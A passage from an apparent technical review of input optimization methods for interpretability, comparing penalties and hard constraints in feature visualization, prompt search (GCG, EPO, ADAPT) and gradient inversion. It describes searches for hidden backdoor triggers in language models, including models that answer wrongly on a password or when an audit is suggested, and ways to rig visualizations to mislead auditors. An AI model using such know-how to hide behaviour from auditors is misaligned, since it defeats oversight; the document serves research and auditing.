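*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses a more elaborate measure of realism for feature visualization. Görgün et al. noticed that images which maximize an activation often repeat the same pattern everywhere, so they instead optimized images to produce internal activations like those of real images.

A channel in an image network records how strongly the network detects some pattern at each place in the image. In a photograph of a dog, a channel that detects eyes might have activations of 0, 0, 1 and 6 at four places. An image covered in eyes might have 7, 8, 9 and 9. VITAL sorts both lists, pairs their values in order, and adjusts the image to reduce the average squared gap, which is 46.5 here. Because sorting discards the positions, only the mix of strong and weak activations matters. Adding an extra eye therefore increases the error instead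 of raising the score.

The reference images are random photographs of a class or, for a neuron inside the network, the image crops that activate it most. Animals often stand on grass, so matching activations alone would add grass to the image for a neuron that detects ears. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target neuron. Small penalties on total variation and on the overall size of the pixel values remove some noise.

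For ResNet50, CLIP recognized the intended class in 66.6% of VITAL's images, compared with 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. The 58 participants in a study also rated VITAL's images higher and described them more accurately. These results are better evidence than VITAL's large lead on FID, a measure of distance between collections of images. This is because Görgün and colleagues computed FID from ResNet50's internal features, and VITAL is designed to match such features. The comparison may also understate MACO's performance, since ResNet50 recognized the intended class in only 29% of the MACO images made for it, well below the rates Fel and colleagues reported with other networks.

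VITAL in effect puts all the weight on realism. The target neuron affects the result only through the choice of reference images and the estimates of relevance. The resulting image is therefore unlikely to reveal a response to anything missing from the reference images, yet finding such responses is one of the main reasons to optimize an input instead of looking through a dataset.

### When no weight gives the right answer

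A penalty may be the wrong tool when there is a definite limit, such as a perplexity above which a filter will block the prompt. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make this argument in *Position* about training neural networks, where the limit might apply to a model's size or its unsafe responses. The mathematics is the same for input optimization.

In convex problems, some weight does recover the constrained answer. When a search maximizes a score, convexity requires the score to curve downward like a hill and the measure of unrealism to curve upward like a bowl. In the earlier example, a limit of 2 on the distance corresponds to $\lambda = 2$ when the score rises by 4 per unit and to $\lambda = 4$ when it rises by 8. The right weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, equals the extra score the search would gain per unit if the limit were slightly looser. Usually nobody knows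 this number before solving the constrained problem.

The scores of neural networks are rarely convex in this sense, and then there may be no right weight. Ramirez and colleagues show this with a problem in one variable:

$$\min_{x \in [0,\,\pi/2]} \cos x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sin x \le \varepsilon$$

A smaller cosine means a better score here, and the sine measures how unrealistic the input is. As $x$ grows, the cosine falls and the sine rises, so the best $x$ is the largest the limit allows, $\arcsin \varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, that is $\pi/6$, or about 0.52, where the cosine is about 0.87.

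The penalized version minimizes $\cos x + \lambda \sin x$. The second derivative, $-\cos x - \lambda \sin x$, is negative throughout the interval, so the function is concave and its minimum is at an endpoint. The function equals 1 at the left endpoint and $\lambda$ at the right.

| $\lambda$ | Value at 0 | Value at $\pi/6$, the right answer | Value at $\pi/2$ | Where the minimum is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
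| 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.5 | $\pi/2$, which breaks the limit |
| 0.577 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.577 | $\pi/2$, which breaks the limit |
| 1 | 1 | 1.37 | 1 | A tie between 0 and $\pi/2$ |
| 2 | 1 | 1.87 | 2 | 0, far inside the limit |

Any weight below 1 has the same effect as no penalty, and any weight above 1 gives $x = 0$, which satisfies the limit but has the worst possible score. The second row uses the Lagrange multiplier, $\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$, which would be the right weight in a convex problem. Here, that weight puts the right answer at the top of the arch, the worst point in the interval.

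Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many attempts. Ramirez and colleagues trained a simple classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They trained it without a penalty and with 19 different penalty weights between 0.0001 and 100. At a weight of 1, the average probability was 54%. At the next weight, 2.15, it was 75%, but accuracy fell from 99.5% to 74%. They concede that a finer search between these two weights might hit the target. In a second experiment, they needed seven training runs to find a weight that removed half of a network's connections.

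Such trial and error is less of a burden in input optimization, where one attempt may take a few minutes rather than a full training run. Another of their objections applies in full. Anyone can check whether a prompt has a perplexity below 400, but $\lambda = 1$ is a setting of the search and does not specify any property of the prompt. Lowering $\lambda$ also relaxes the requirement, though it can look like routine tuning.

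### Raising the weight until the limit holds

The simplest repair that Ramirez and colleagues discuss is to let the weight respond to the search. After each step, a Lagrangian method updates it by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(u(x) - \varepsilon)\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the limit and $\eta$ a step size. Suppose the limit is a cross-entropy of 6 and $\eta$ is 0.1. While the prompt has a cross-entropy of 8, the weight rises by 0.2 per step. If the cross-entropy falls to 5, the weight drops by 0.1 per step and the search can pursue the score again. The method of Wachter and colleagues is similar, except that their weight only ever rises and enforces the target output instead of the realism.

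On the classification task, this method reached the 70% target with 15 of the 20 step sizes, at an accuracy of 84%. It failed with the five smallest, including zero, because the weight rose too slowly or not at all. In every successful run the weight settled near 1.8, between the two fixed weights whose results had landed on either side of the target. Each run took about 5% longer than one with a fixed weight.

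The plain update fails on the cosine problem. At any given weight the curve is still an arch, so $x$ slides toward one end, the weight changes too late, and the search either swings back and forth or gets stuck at an end. Making the weight depend on the current violation as well as the accumulated total fixes this, because the weight then jumps as soon as $x$ crosses the limit. With this change, the method found the right answer for all eight limits that Ramirez and colleagues tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. The change is equivalent to adding a term $\tfrac{\rho}{2}(\sin x - \varepsilon)^2$ to the objective. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, any $\rho$ above 1.54 bends the top of the arch into a local minimum, where a search that starts nearby can settle. The added term also introduces another setting to tune, $\rho$.

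Penalizing only the excess over the limit also repairs the example. The objective becomes

$$\cos x + \lambda \max(0,\; \sin x - \varepsilon)$$

Below the limit there is no penalty, so $x$ moves up to the limit. Above it, the penalty can outweigh the gain. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, every weight above 1.73 makes $\pi/6$ the minimum, so a wide range of weights works, whereas none did before. The threshold in *ADAPT* has this form, although its weight rises on a fixed schedule whether or not the prompts exceed the threshold. A local search can still fail if it starts too far above the limit. With a weight of 2, a search that starts beyond $x = 1.11$ ends at $\pi/2$.

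All these repairs require someone to specify a limit. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may be better when the quantity is a preference with no clear threshold, because a hard limit would impose a sharper cutoff than the problem justifies.

### When nobody knows the limit

Realism is often such a preference. No one can say in advance whether a prompt with a perplexity of 300 is too strange to explain a neuron, and the answer may depend on how much more strongly it activates the neuron than a prompt with a perplexity of 100. This is the best argument for a soft penalty. It applies to the weight as well, and Thompson and colleagues say that they have no reliable rule for choosing $\lambda$ in advance. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), avoids the choice by using many weights at once:

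1. Start with eight random prompts of twelve tokens. Assign each one a weight, from 0.1 to 10, with each weight about 1.9 times the one before.
2. Make 32 single-token variants of each prompt, as in GCG, but use the gradient of the prompt's own penalized score. This gives 256 candidates.
3. Run the model on all the candidates. For each of the eight weights, keep the candidate with the best penalized score. One candidate may fill several places, and forbidding this made the results substantially worse.
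4. Every 30 rounds, draw a random weight between 0.667 and 6, keep the prompt that scores best under it and discard the rest. The results get worse at first, but ten rounds later they are typically better at every level of fluency than before the restart.
5. At the end, report the best prompts as a curve that shows how the score rises as fluency falls.

The model that judges fluency can differ from the target model if both divide text into the same tokens. Thompson and colleagues found that larger judge models led to prompts that were easier for people to understand.

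In one test, the target was the word "dog". A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the search maximized the gap between the logit of "dog" and the highest logit of any other token. A positive gap means "dog" is the most likely next token. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it and gives the weights at which each prompt has the best penalized score of the seven.

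| Prompt | Logit difference | Perplexity | Weights that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | −1.58 | 72 | above 10.9 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 0.97 | 91 | 5.1 to 10.9 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your | 1.13 | 94 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 3.24 | 208 | 0.71 to 2.7 |
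| canine not running and shown by 1. >The | 3.59 | 341 | 0.33 to 0.71 |
| canine not running="… | 4.57 | 6,718 | 0.05 to 0.33 |
| canine reading Bh triv… | 4.62 | 18,840 | below 0.05 |

With the first prompt, "dog" is about a fifth as likely as the model's top prediction. Changing "a" to "your" makes "dog" the top prediction with almost no loss of fluency. By a perplexity of 208, the logit difference has made 78% of its total rise. The last step nearly triples the perplexity but raises the logit difference by only 0.05. The full curve shows that the model doesn't need gibberish to predict "dog", though the final prompt alone might suggest that it does.

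The table also shows that a weight controls realism poorly. Weights of 0.8 and 2.6 select the same prompt, but raising the weight from 2.6 to 2.7 lowers the logit difference from 3.24 to 1.13. The first and last prompts are selected only at weights outside the range that EPO used, so the published curve probably includes prompts from earlier rounds.

A curve lets researchers choose a prompt after seeing the options. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, used EPO to find short prompts that make a model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with whatever the user believes. They set no fluency cutoff, tested prompts from along the curve on new questions, and concentrated on those from the middle. The prompts with the strongest effects were often fragments that mixed several languages.

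Saini and colleagues got more readable prompts by changing the search's starting point. One search began with "Let's think critically and disagree if necessary" and ended with "think twice and ask if necessary. Yet". The rate of sycophantic answers fell from 69% to 56%, where 50% means no bias either way. The starting point can therefore affect how realistic the result is, independently of the penalty.

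Graham and colleagues use larger jumps to get EPO unstuck. In one variant, a language model periodically rewrites the current prompts. In another, the algorithm freezes the tokens that contribute most to the score, along with a few random ones, and a second model fills in the rest with fluent text. This approach combines a penalty with a form of projection, which is only rough because the search can drift into gibberish between rewrites.

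### Prompts that no weight selects

Choosing by weighted sums has the same weakness as the cosine example. Suppose the search for "dog" had also found a prompt with a logit difference of 4.0 and a perplexity of 1,800. With a perplexity limit of 2,000, it would be the best prompt, ahead of the one at 3.59. But it would not have the best penalized score at any weight. At weights below 0.33, the prompt with a logit difference of 4.57 scores better, and at higher weights the one at 3.59 does. This is because the new prompt lies below the straight line between those two on a graph of logit difference against cross-entropy, and a point below such a line never has the best weighted sum.

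Thompson and colleagues published curves for three target words. In each curve, the gain per nat shrinks as cross-entropy increases. Selecting prompts by weighted sums always produces this pattern, so the smooth curves are not evidence that the dents contain no prompts.

Ramirez and colleagues note that a hard limit can reach every best trade-off, including those in a dent. EPO already computes the score and cross-entropy of every candidate, so it could record the highest-scoring one below each of several perplexity cutoffs with almost no extra computation. This would recover any prompts in a dent that the search happened to visit, though the weights would still steer the search away from them. Graham and colleagues already combine the two approaches by using a penalty during the search and applying their cross-entropy limits only to the results.

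## What direct comparisons of the methods show

A case simple enough to solve by hand shows how the methods differ when the search works perfectly. Suppose a score is the sum of 10,000 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01, and real data vary only in the first 100 inputs. The search may change each input by at most 0.03.

With no other limit, the best change moves every input by 0.03 and raises the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3.00. The 9,900 inputs that never vary in real data contribute 2.97 of that. Searching over only the 100 inputs that do vary raises the score by 0.03, whether the search uses a generator or projection.

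A soft penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ times the squared length of the off-data part of the change from the score. Changing one off-data input by $\delta$ then adds $0.01\,\delta - \lambda\delta^2/2$ to the penalized score, which is highest at $\delta = 0.01/\lambda$.

| Method | Gain in score | Part of the gain that is off-data |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 0.03 per input only | 3.00 | 2.97 |
| Squared penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 1.02 | 0.99 |
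| Squared penalty, $\lambda = 100$ | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Search over the 100 real inputs | 0.03 | 0 |
| Absolute-value penalty, $\lambda$ above 0.01 | 0.03 | 0 |

With the squared penalty at $\lambda = 100$, a quarter of the gain still comes from off-data inputs. No finite weight removes this off-data gain completely, because the squared penalty on a very small change is close to zero. A penalty on the absolute size of the change subtracts $\lambda$ per unit, however small the change. If $\lambda$ is above 0.01, this penalty exceeds the gain from moving an off-data input, so the search leaves all 9,900 unchanged. Below 0.01, the search moves each of them the full 0.03, as it would with no penalty.

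A hard constraint works well when the allowed set is right, but a soft penalty can lose less if the description of real data contains a mistake. Suppose one of the 9,900 inputs varies in real data and has a weight of 1. A search restricted to the first 100 inputs can't change it and misses a gain of 0.03. The squared penalty with $\lambda = 100$ lets it move by 0.01, for a gain of 0.01. An absolute-value penalty just above 0.01 lets it move the full distance while still blocking the others.

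The example leaves out how hard the search can be, because a linear score has no local maxima where a search could get stuck. With real networks, a method can perform better because its constraint suits the task or because its search works better, and most published comparisons change both.

### Three ways to keep pixels in range

In an early comparison, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) considered three ways to keep every pixel of an adversarial image between 0 and 1. They changed only how the search enforced this constraint.

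Projected gradient descent clips the pixels after each step. Carlini and Wagner warn that this can work poorly with optimizers that carry over part of their previous steps, such as gradient descent with momentum. Clipping puts a pixel back in range, but the optimizer's next step still includes part of the earlier steps that pushed it out.

Their second option lets the pixels take any value and clips them only when computing the score. Pixels at 1.2 and 1.3 then both count as 1, so a small change to either doesn't affect the score. The gradient for these pixels is therefore zero, and the search can get stuck there.

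The third option computes each pixel with a tanh function, the simple generator that Stutz and colleagues later used. Carlini and Wagner describe it as a smoothed version of clipping that avoids the regions where optimization gets stuck. It also works with any ordinary optimizer. They tried plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam (which adapts the step size for each variable), and all three found equally good solutions.

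The tanh version remained in use. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) gives the full attack, which minimizes

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, f(x')$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the altered image that the tanh curve produces, and $f$ is low when the classifier is wrong. The attack therefore combines a hard limit on pixel values with a soft penalty on the size of the change. Later work improved the soft part. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) adjusts the direction and the length of the change separately, and found changes about as small as the best existing attacks did, in as few as 100 steps.

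The attack can still fail for reasons unrelated to realism. The 2025 paper studies classifiers with a "tropical" layer, for which each gradient step is chosen to reduce only one component of the score. The next step may raise that component again while reducing another. The paper proposes a version of the attack adapted to this layer, so a failure of the standard version is weak evidence that such a classifier is robust.

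### Prompts with and without a fluency penalty

The largest comparison for text is ContextBench, which Graham and colleagues built from 715 tasks. Of these, 205 involve activating a feature of a sparse autoencoder. Another 500 involve rewriting a sentence in a short story so that a language model continues the story with a different word. The last ten involve finding the hidden trigger that makes a specially trained model misbehave.

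One study compared GCG, which swaps tokens without considering fluency, with EPO, which adds a cross-entropy penalty at several weights. It also tested EPO with inpainting, in which a second model periodically rewrites the less important tokens. For a method without access to the model's internals, the researchers showed GPT-4o a description of the feature and the texts that activate it most, then asked it to write prompts.

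The table gives results for features of Gemma 2 2B. Each percentage is the share of features for which the method in that row produced the stronger activation, counting only prompts with cross-entropy from 3 to 9.

| Method | Beats GCG | Beats EPO | Beats EPO with inpainting | Beats GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | – | 6.3% | 7.6% | 82.1% |
| EPO | 92.4% | – | 37.0% | 97.3% |
| EPO with inpainting | 92.4% | 60.0% | – | 98.6% |
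| GPT-4o | 17.9% | 2.7% | 1.4% | – |

Inpainting helped a little, if at all. The 95% confidence interval for its 60.0% win rate over EPO runs from 50.5% to 69.6%.

GPT-4o did poorly partly because of the descriptions it received. One feature responded mostly to the number "1", but its description was misleading. GPT-4o followed that description, while EPO found the number. EPO and its variants also beat the strongest dataset examples on about 95% of features.

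GPT-4o did much better on the stories, where it was given the target word, and beat EPO on 87.5% of them. This result depends on the fluency limits. Across all outputs, the two methods improved the target word's score by nearly the same amount on average, 2.40 for EPO and 2.39 for GPT-4o. Among outputs within the limits, EPO's average fell to 1.80, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. GCG produced no story sentence within the limits.

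A fluency penalty also didn't stop EPO from using shortcuts. Graham and colleagues inspected 20 stories by hand and found that EPO and GCG had each simply inserted the target word in eight of them. A variant in which GPT-4o periodically rewrites EPO's candidates did so in only two.

None of the token searches was good at finding hidden triggers. Three of the models answered science questions incorrectly when the prompt contained a password. For the one-token password "flower", EPO recovered the trigger in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%, a difference of about one prompt in a sample of 50. Neither method recovered the longer passwords, "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower".

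The likely cause is the score. If the model misbehaves only when it sees the complete phrase, getting one word right doesn't raise the score, so the score can't guide a search that changes one token at a time. Changing what the search maximizes can fix this, unlike changing the penalty weight. Graham and colleagues studied a model that answered incorrectly when the prompt suggested an audit, and used known triggers to train a detector on the model's internal activations. When EPO maximized the detector's output instead, its prompts caused wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. However, an auditor looking for an unknown trigger wouldn't have the examples needed to train such a detector.

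### Whether fluency helps the search

Cardoso and colleagues questioned whether prompts that visualize features need to be fluent. A fluency penalty could help by steering the search away from poor local maxima among gibberish prompts, or by making the results easier to understand.

To test the first idea, they added a fluency penalty to GCG and changed nothing else. They used weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9 on 50 features from later layers of Gemma 2 2B, chosen to include many difficult ones. Higher weights weakened activations across the whole set, so the penalty hindered the search.

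Three raters, one of them an author, rated prompts for 60 features on a scale from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). Adding a penalty with a weight of 1 did not significantly change the ratings of GCG's prompts. For GCG without the penalty, stronger activation was associated with higher ratings (correlation 0.645).

The raters could see an explanation of each feature and its strongest dataset examples, so they could spot a pattern among nonsense tokens more easily than someone trying to work out what an unfamiliar feature does. The test shows that gibberish prompts often contain the right pattern, but a penalty might still help a person who doesn't yet know the pattern.

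Their own algorithm, ADAPT, earned significantly higher ratings than GCG with or without the penalty. ADAPT also uses a fluency penalty, but it increases the penalty's weight late in the search and applies the penalty only above a threshold. It also starts from text to which the language model assigns high probability, and develops several groups of prompts separately. The ratings don't show which of these changes helped.

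### Why the two text comparisons disagree

EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of features in ContextBench, but in the main experiment of Cardoso and colleagues, on 486 features, it did so on only 36.8%. The studies measured different things in different ways:

| | ContextBench | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that count | Cross-entropy from 3 to 9 | All |
| Prompt length | 36 tokens | 10 tokens for GCG, 8 to 15 for EPO |
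| Rounds of search | 150 | 50 |
| GCG's search | One prompt per run | Six prompts, each developed independently |
| EPO's search | Eight prompts per run, competing with each other | Six prompts, competing with each other |
| Layers of Gemma 2 2B | 15 and above | Six layers from 3 to 25 |
| EPO beats GCG | 92.4% | 36.8% |

The fluency limits put GCG at a disadvantage in ContextBench, where GCG produced at least one acceptable prompt for 80 features and EPO did so for 101. But the limits can't explain the whole gap, because across all outputs, acceptable or not, EPO's prompts averaged 3.33 times the strongest activation in the dataset and GCG's averaged 2.18 times.

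The number of attempts probably matters more. In ContextBench, EPO could try eight times as many candidates per round as GCG. Cardoso and colleagues gave both methods six prompts and 32 candidates per prompt, but GCG ran a separate search for each prompt, and only the best result counted. EPO's prompts compete for places in a shared pool, so they soon become small variations on one another.

Separate searches are valuable when results depend heavily on luck. If a single search has a 30% chance of finding a strong prompt, the chance that at least one of six succeeds is $1 - 0.7^6$, or 88%. Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG's results do depend heavily on luck. When they repeated the search from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically differed by about 20% of the highest activation in the dataset.

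In ContextBench, the ranking also reversed when the score was a feature's average activation over the whole prompt instead of its peak. GCG then beat EPO on 68.4% of features, still within the fluency limits. GCG had 306 outputs in the peak-activation experiment and 2,391 in this one, while EPO went from 838 to 1,196. The extra attempts may explain much of the change, although the different score could also favor GCG.

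The two headline percentages therefore don't measure the same thing. Cardoso and colleagues' test in which only the penalty changed is better evidence of the penalty's effect, and in that test the penalty reduced activation. A fair test of whether the gain in fluency is worth that loss would run both methods from the same number of independent starts and compare their best activations at several levels of fluency.

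### Planted triggers in an image classifier

Comparing visualizations is difficult because nobody knows what a correct one would look like. Casper, Li and colleagues got around this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) by planting faults in a classifier and testing whether people could find them. They retrained ResNet50, a standard image network, so that 12 triggers each caused a chosen wrong label. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into the image, such as a smiley face. Four changed the style of the whole image, for example to look like jellybeans. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the classifier label any photograph containing one a "cicada".

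They then ran seven existing methods, without giving them any images that contained the triggers. For each method, 100 people saw the ten best images for each trigger and picked the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Method | How it restricts the image | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Patch search through BigGAN | Generator that learned from photographs | 47% |
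| Visualization of the wrong label's output neuron, drawn by a small network | Generator that favors smooth shapes | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | Total variation penalty on pixels | 30% |
| Visualization of inner neurons, drawn by a small network | Generator that favors smooth shapes | 24% |
| TABOR, a method for detecting planted triggers | Penalties on the size and strength of the trigger | 18% |
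| Visualization of the output neuron, Fourier method | Search over wave patterns | 12% |
| Visualization of inner neurons, Fourier method | Search over wave patterns | 12% |

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues introduced the patch search through BigGAN in 2021. The search's lead doesn't prove that generators are better than penalties, because the methods also differ in what they optimize. A patch has to change the label of many different photographs, while a visualization only has to activate a neuron. The two visualizations of the output neuron make a fairer comparison, since they share a target and differ in how they represent the image. Drawing the image with a small network gave 37%, and the Fourier method did no better than guessing.

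The averages also combine very different results for different types of trigger. People who saw the BigGAN patches were right about 80% of the time for the four ordinary objects but about 12% of the time for the four styles, which is no better than guessing. A patch covers only part of a photograph, so it shows a change to the whole image poorly. TABOR, which could alter the whole image when looking for styles, scored about 27% on them, the highest of the seven methods. This is still too low to be useful, but a method's restrictions clearly affect which faults it can show.

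The ranking also depended on the judge. When Casper and colleagues had CLIP answer the same questions, its average confidence in the right answer was 6% for the BigGAN patches and 21% for the Fourier images of the output neuron. CLIP therefore ranked the method that worked best for people below one of those that worked worst for them. This is a reason for caution about comparisons that rely on a model to judge how recognizable a visualization is.

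A competition the following year built on the benchmark. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that a version of BigGAN fine-tuned to generate patches set a new record. They had also planted four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The team with the fine-tuned generator used it to find all four.

Realism alone did not decide the competition's results. The team with the most realistic images, which it refined with a diffusion model, identified three of the four secret triggers. Another team also found three by optimizing pixels with only light restrictions, to avoid adding sensible-looking details that the classifier had never learned. A method that generates no images and instead measures how sensitive the classifier is to different words found all four. The styles in the original benchmark remained very hard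 for people to identify.

Planted faults are probably easier to find than real ones, because this kind of training creates an unusually strong link between the trigger and the wrong label. The exact percentages may not carry over to other faults, because the test used only 12 triggers and multiple-choice answers.

### Predicting what activates a neuron

A visualization that explains a neuron should help a person predict how the neuron will respond to a new image. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1, an early image network, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a different part of each copy with a square in the average color of the pixels it hid. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

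Before choosing, participants in four groups saw nine reference images for the unit. The first group saw optimized images, made with the method from the article *Feature Visualization*, and the second saw the photographs that activated the unit most. The third saw a mixture of the two, and the fourth saw photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. A control group saw no reference images.

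Participants who saw optimized images were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% to 67% for the other kinds of reference image and 60% for the control group. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible was right 63% of the time. The optimized images therefore helped slightly, but no more than photographs did.

Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the small differences. The two lead authors also did the task and scored 69% with optimized images, 73% with photographs and 62% with no references. The task itself may limit what anyone can achieve. All squares were the same size, so they couldn't isolate the exact part of an image that mattered. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two copies produced very different activations.

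These results concern one method from 2017. Two newer methods, MACO and VITAL, produced images that people understood better or rated higher than those from older methods. But the studies of MACO and VITAL mainly compared optimized images with each other, so they don't show whether the newer images would help people more than photographs do in a prediction test like this one.

### Hard and soft versions of the same constraint

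*Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) compares the two methods unusually directly by enforcing the same constraint in both a hard and a soft form. In federated learning, participants train a shared model by sending a server gradients, which describe how the model's weights should change, instead of their data. In a gradient inversion attack, the server tries to recover the participants' private images by searching for images that would produce the same gradients. This problem has a known right answer, which is the private images themselves.

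The gradients themselves restrict where the images can be. For each neuron $j$ in the first layer of a simple network, dividing the gradient of its weights by the gradient of its bias (a constant that the neuron adds to its input) gives

$$u_j = \frac{\sum_i \delta_{ij}\, x_i}{\sum_i \delta_{ij}}$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th private image and $\delta_{ij}$ measures how much that image's error pulls on the neuron. This is a weighted average of the images, though some weights may be negative. If there are two images, every $u_j$ lies on the straight line through them, so an attacker who knows a few of these points knows the line. Without the division, the gradients still reveal a flat space through the origin that contains the images. Bouros and Liavas call the two versions affine and linear.

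The hard form searches only inside this space. For 16 color images of 32 by 32 pixels, the linear version leaves 256 values to adjust instead of 49,152. The soft form adjusts every pixel and penalizes the squared distance from the space.

On a small network, the soft form recovered the images better than the hard form in 35 of 40 comparisons, which covered two datasets, two types of neuron, five batch sizes and both versions of the constraint. For example, with 128 images from Tiny-ImageNet, the affine version's average error was 0.092 in the soft form and 0.174 in the hard form, on a scale where 0 means two images look identical.

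On VGG-16, a larger network, the search recovered the images' internal activations instead of the images, and the hard constraint did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. With 64 images and known labels, the linear version reached a similarity to the true activations of 0.991 with the hard constraint and 0.738 with the soft penalty (1 is a perfect match).

Bouros and Liavas don't identify the reason for this reversal. The range of legal values may be a factor. Pixels must stay between 0 and 1, and the soft form can clip them after every step. In the hard form, the two constraints conflict because clipping could move an image out of the allowed space. Internal activations have no upper limit. Each result averages only five batches, so small differences between the forms may be due to chance.

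Extra attempts also helped the search, as they did for text. Both forms sometimes recovered one image twice and missed another. Searching for 32 images when there were only 16 reduced the affine version's error on CIFAR-10 from 0.161 to 0.034 in the soft form and from 0.119 to 0.042 in the hard form. These figures count only the best 16 images, so an attacker would have to recognize and discard the bad ones to match them.

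The constraint's usefulness depends on how accurately the space is estimated. In one setting, ten or fewer neurons in the second layer were active, too few to estimate the space for that layer, and an older attack did better with batches of 32 or more. Participants can also add noise to the gradients to protect their data, which makes the estimated space slightly wrong. Bouros and Liavas tested this with batches of 32 images. On the small network, the soft form generally recovered more than the hard form, except under the heaviest noise, when every method did badly. On VGG-16, the soft form's advantage was greatest under heavy noise and shrank as the gradients became cleaner. The hard form can't leave the estimated space, and with noisy gradients the true images may lie just outside it.

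## How unrealistic inputs and the constraints themselves mislead

An unconstrained search can find a response that the model never gives in actual use, and a researcher may mistake it for ordinary behavior. A realism constraint prevents some of these mistakes but can cause others. It can fill an image with details that the target model ignores, or remove a pattern that the model relies on.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) studies TRIBE v2, a model that predicts brain activity. An optimized stimulus raised the predicted activity of a face-responsive brain region about four times as much as a portrait photograph did. The paper warns that this doesn't mean the model treats the stimulus as a face in any everyday sense. The search found a point that activates the relevant internal directions more strongly than photographs can.

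### A unit with two behaviors

Geirhos and colleagues built networks in which a unit's visualization is unrelated to its response to photographs. They began with Inception-V1, which has a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to donuts. They wanted to add a unit $A$ that would respond to feathers in photographs but look like a donut detector when visualized.

The circuit needs a classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualization. It is really a small network of its own, and it is almost always right. Two more units, $B$ and $C$, complete the circuit of six:

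$$B = \max(0,\; D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\; F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C$$

The constant $k$ is larger than any activation of $D$ or $F$, say 100. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so $B$ is zero, $C$ equals $F$, and $A$ responds only to feathers. For a visualization, $E = 0$, so $C$ is zero, $B$ equals $D$, and $A$ responds only to donuts. The search starts from random noise, which the classifier already labels a visualization, so the gradient points toward a donut from the first step.

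Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer such a circuit, so that each displayed the visualization of a different class. They could also make a unit display the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%, because the classifier occasionally misclassifies a photograph as a visualization. On photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes, 98.62% of the network's predictions stayed the same.

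Another version needs no classifier. It adds "silent" units, which stay at zero unless the input activates them more strongly than any natural image does. Visualizations usually exceed that level, so the silent units determine what the search produces. In a ResNet-50, this made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. Starting the search from a photograph made no difference. Stopping the search at natural activation levels might avoid this trick, but Geirhos and colleagues expect that someone could then adapt it.

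These methods require control over the model. A company might use them to hide something from an auditor, though Geirhos and colleagues present them mainly as a proof of concept. Manipulation doesn't require extra circuits. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) altered a ResNet-50 so that visualizing its "wolf spider" unit gave an image resembling a Dalmatian, while the network still classified 75.13% of test images correctly.

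### Different paths through an ordinary network

Most networks have not been tampered with, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They reasoned that if a visualization explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

For each layer, they ranked the units by activation and measured how well the rankings for two images agreed. They scaled the results so that 1 is the average agreement between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the agreement between photographs of different classes. Through about the first two thirds of the layers, visualizations scored close to 0, so the rankings for a visualization of "cat" agreed with those for a photograph of a cat about as little as the rankings for a photograph of a pizza did.

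Agreement rose in the last third, but some rise is unavoidable because the search maximizes a unit in the last layer. Low agreement in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and colors, would be harmless. The mismatch in the middle layers matters more because researchers commonly describe those layers as detecting parts of objects.

The visualizations might have failed only because they are out-of-distribution. Geirhos and colleagues checked this with two other collections of photographs, one with no ImageNet classes. In both, photographs of the same class still matched each other far more closely than visualizations matched photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore doesn't explain the result, though visualizations may lie much further from the training data than either collection.

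The test covered one network, one visualization method and ten classes, because comparing every pair of images would have taken about 1,800 years of computing. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization is best for generating hypotheses, not for confirming them.

### What a maximum leaves open

Even a perfectly realistic visualization would only show where a unit responds most strongly. Geirhos and colleagues prove that this reveals very little about its other responses. Two units that read an image with two pixels are enough to show why. Each pixel ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

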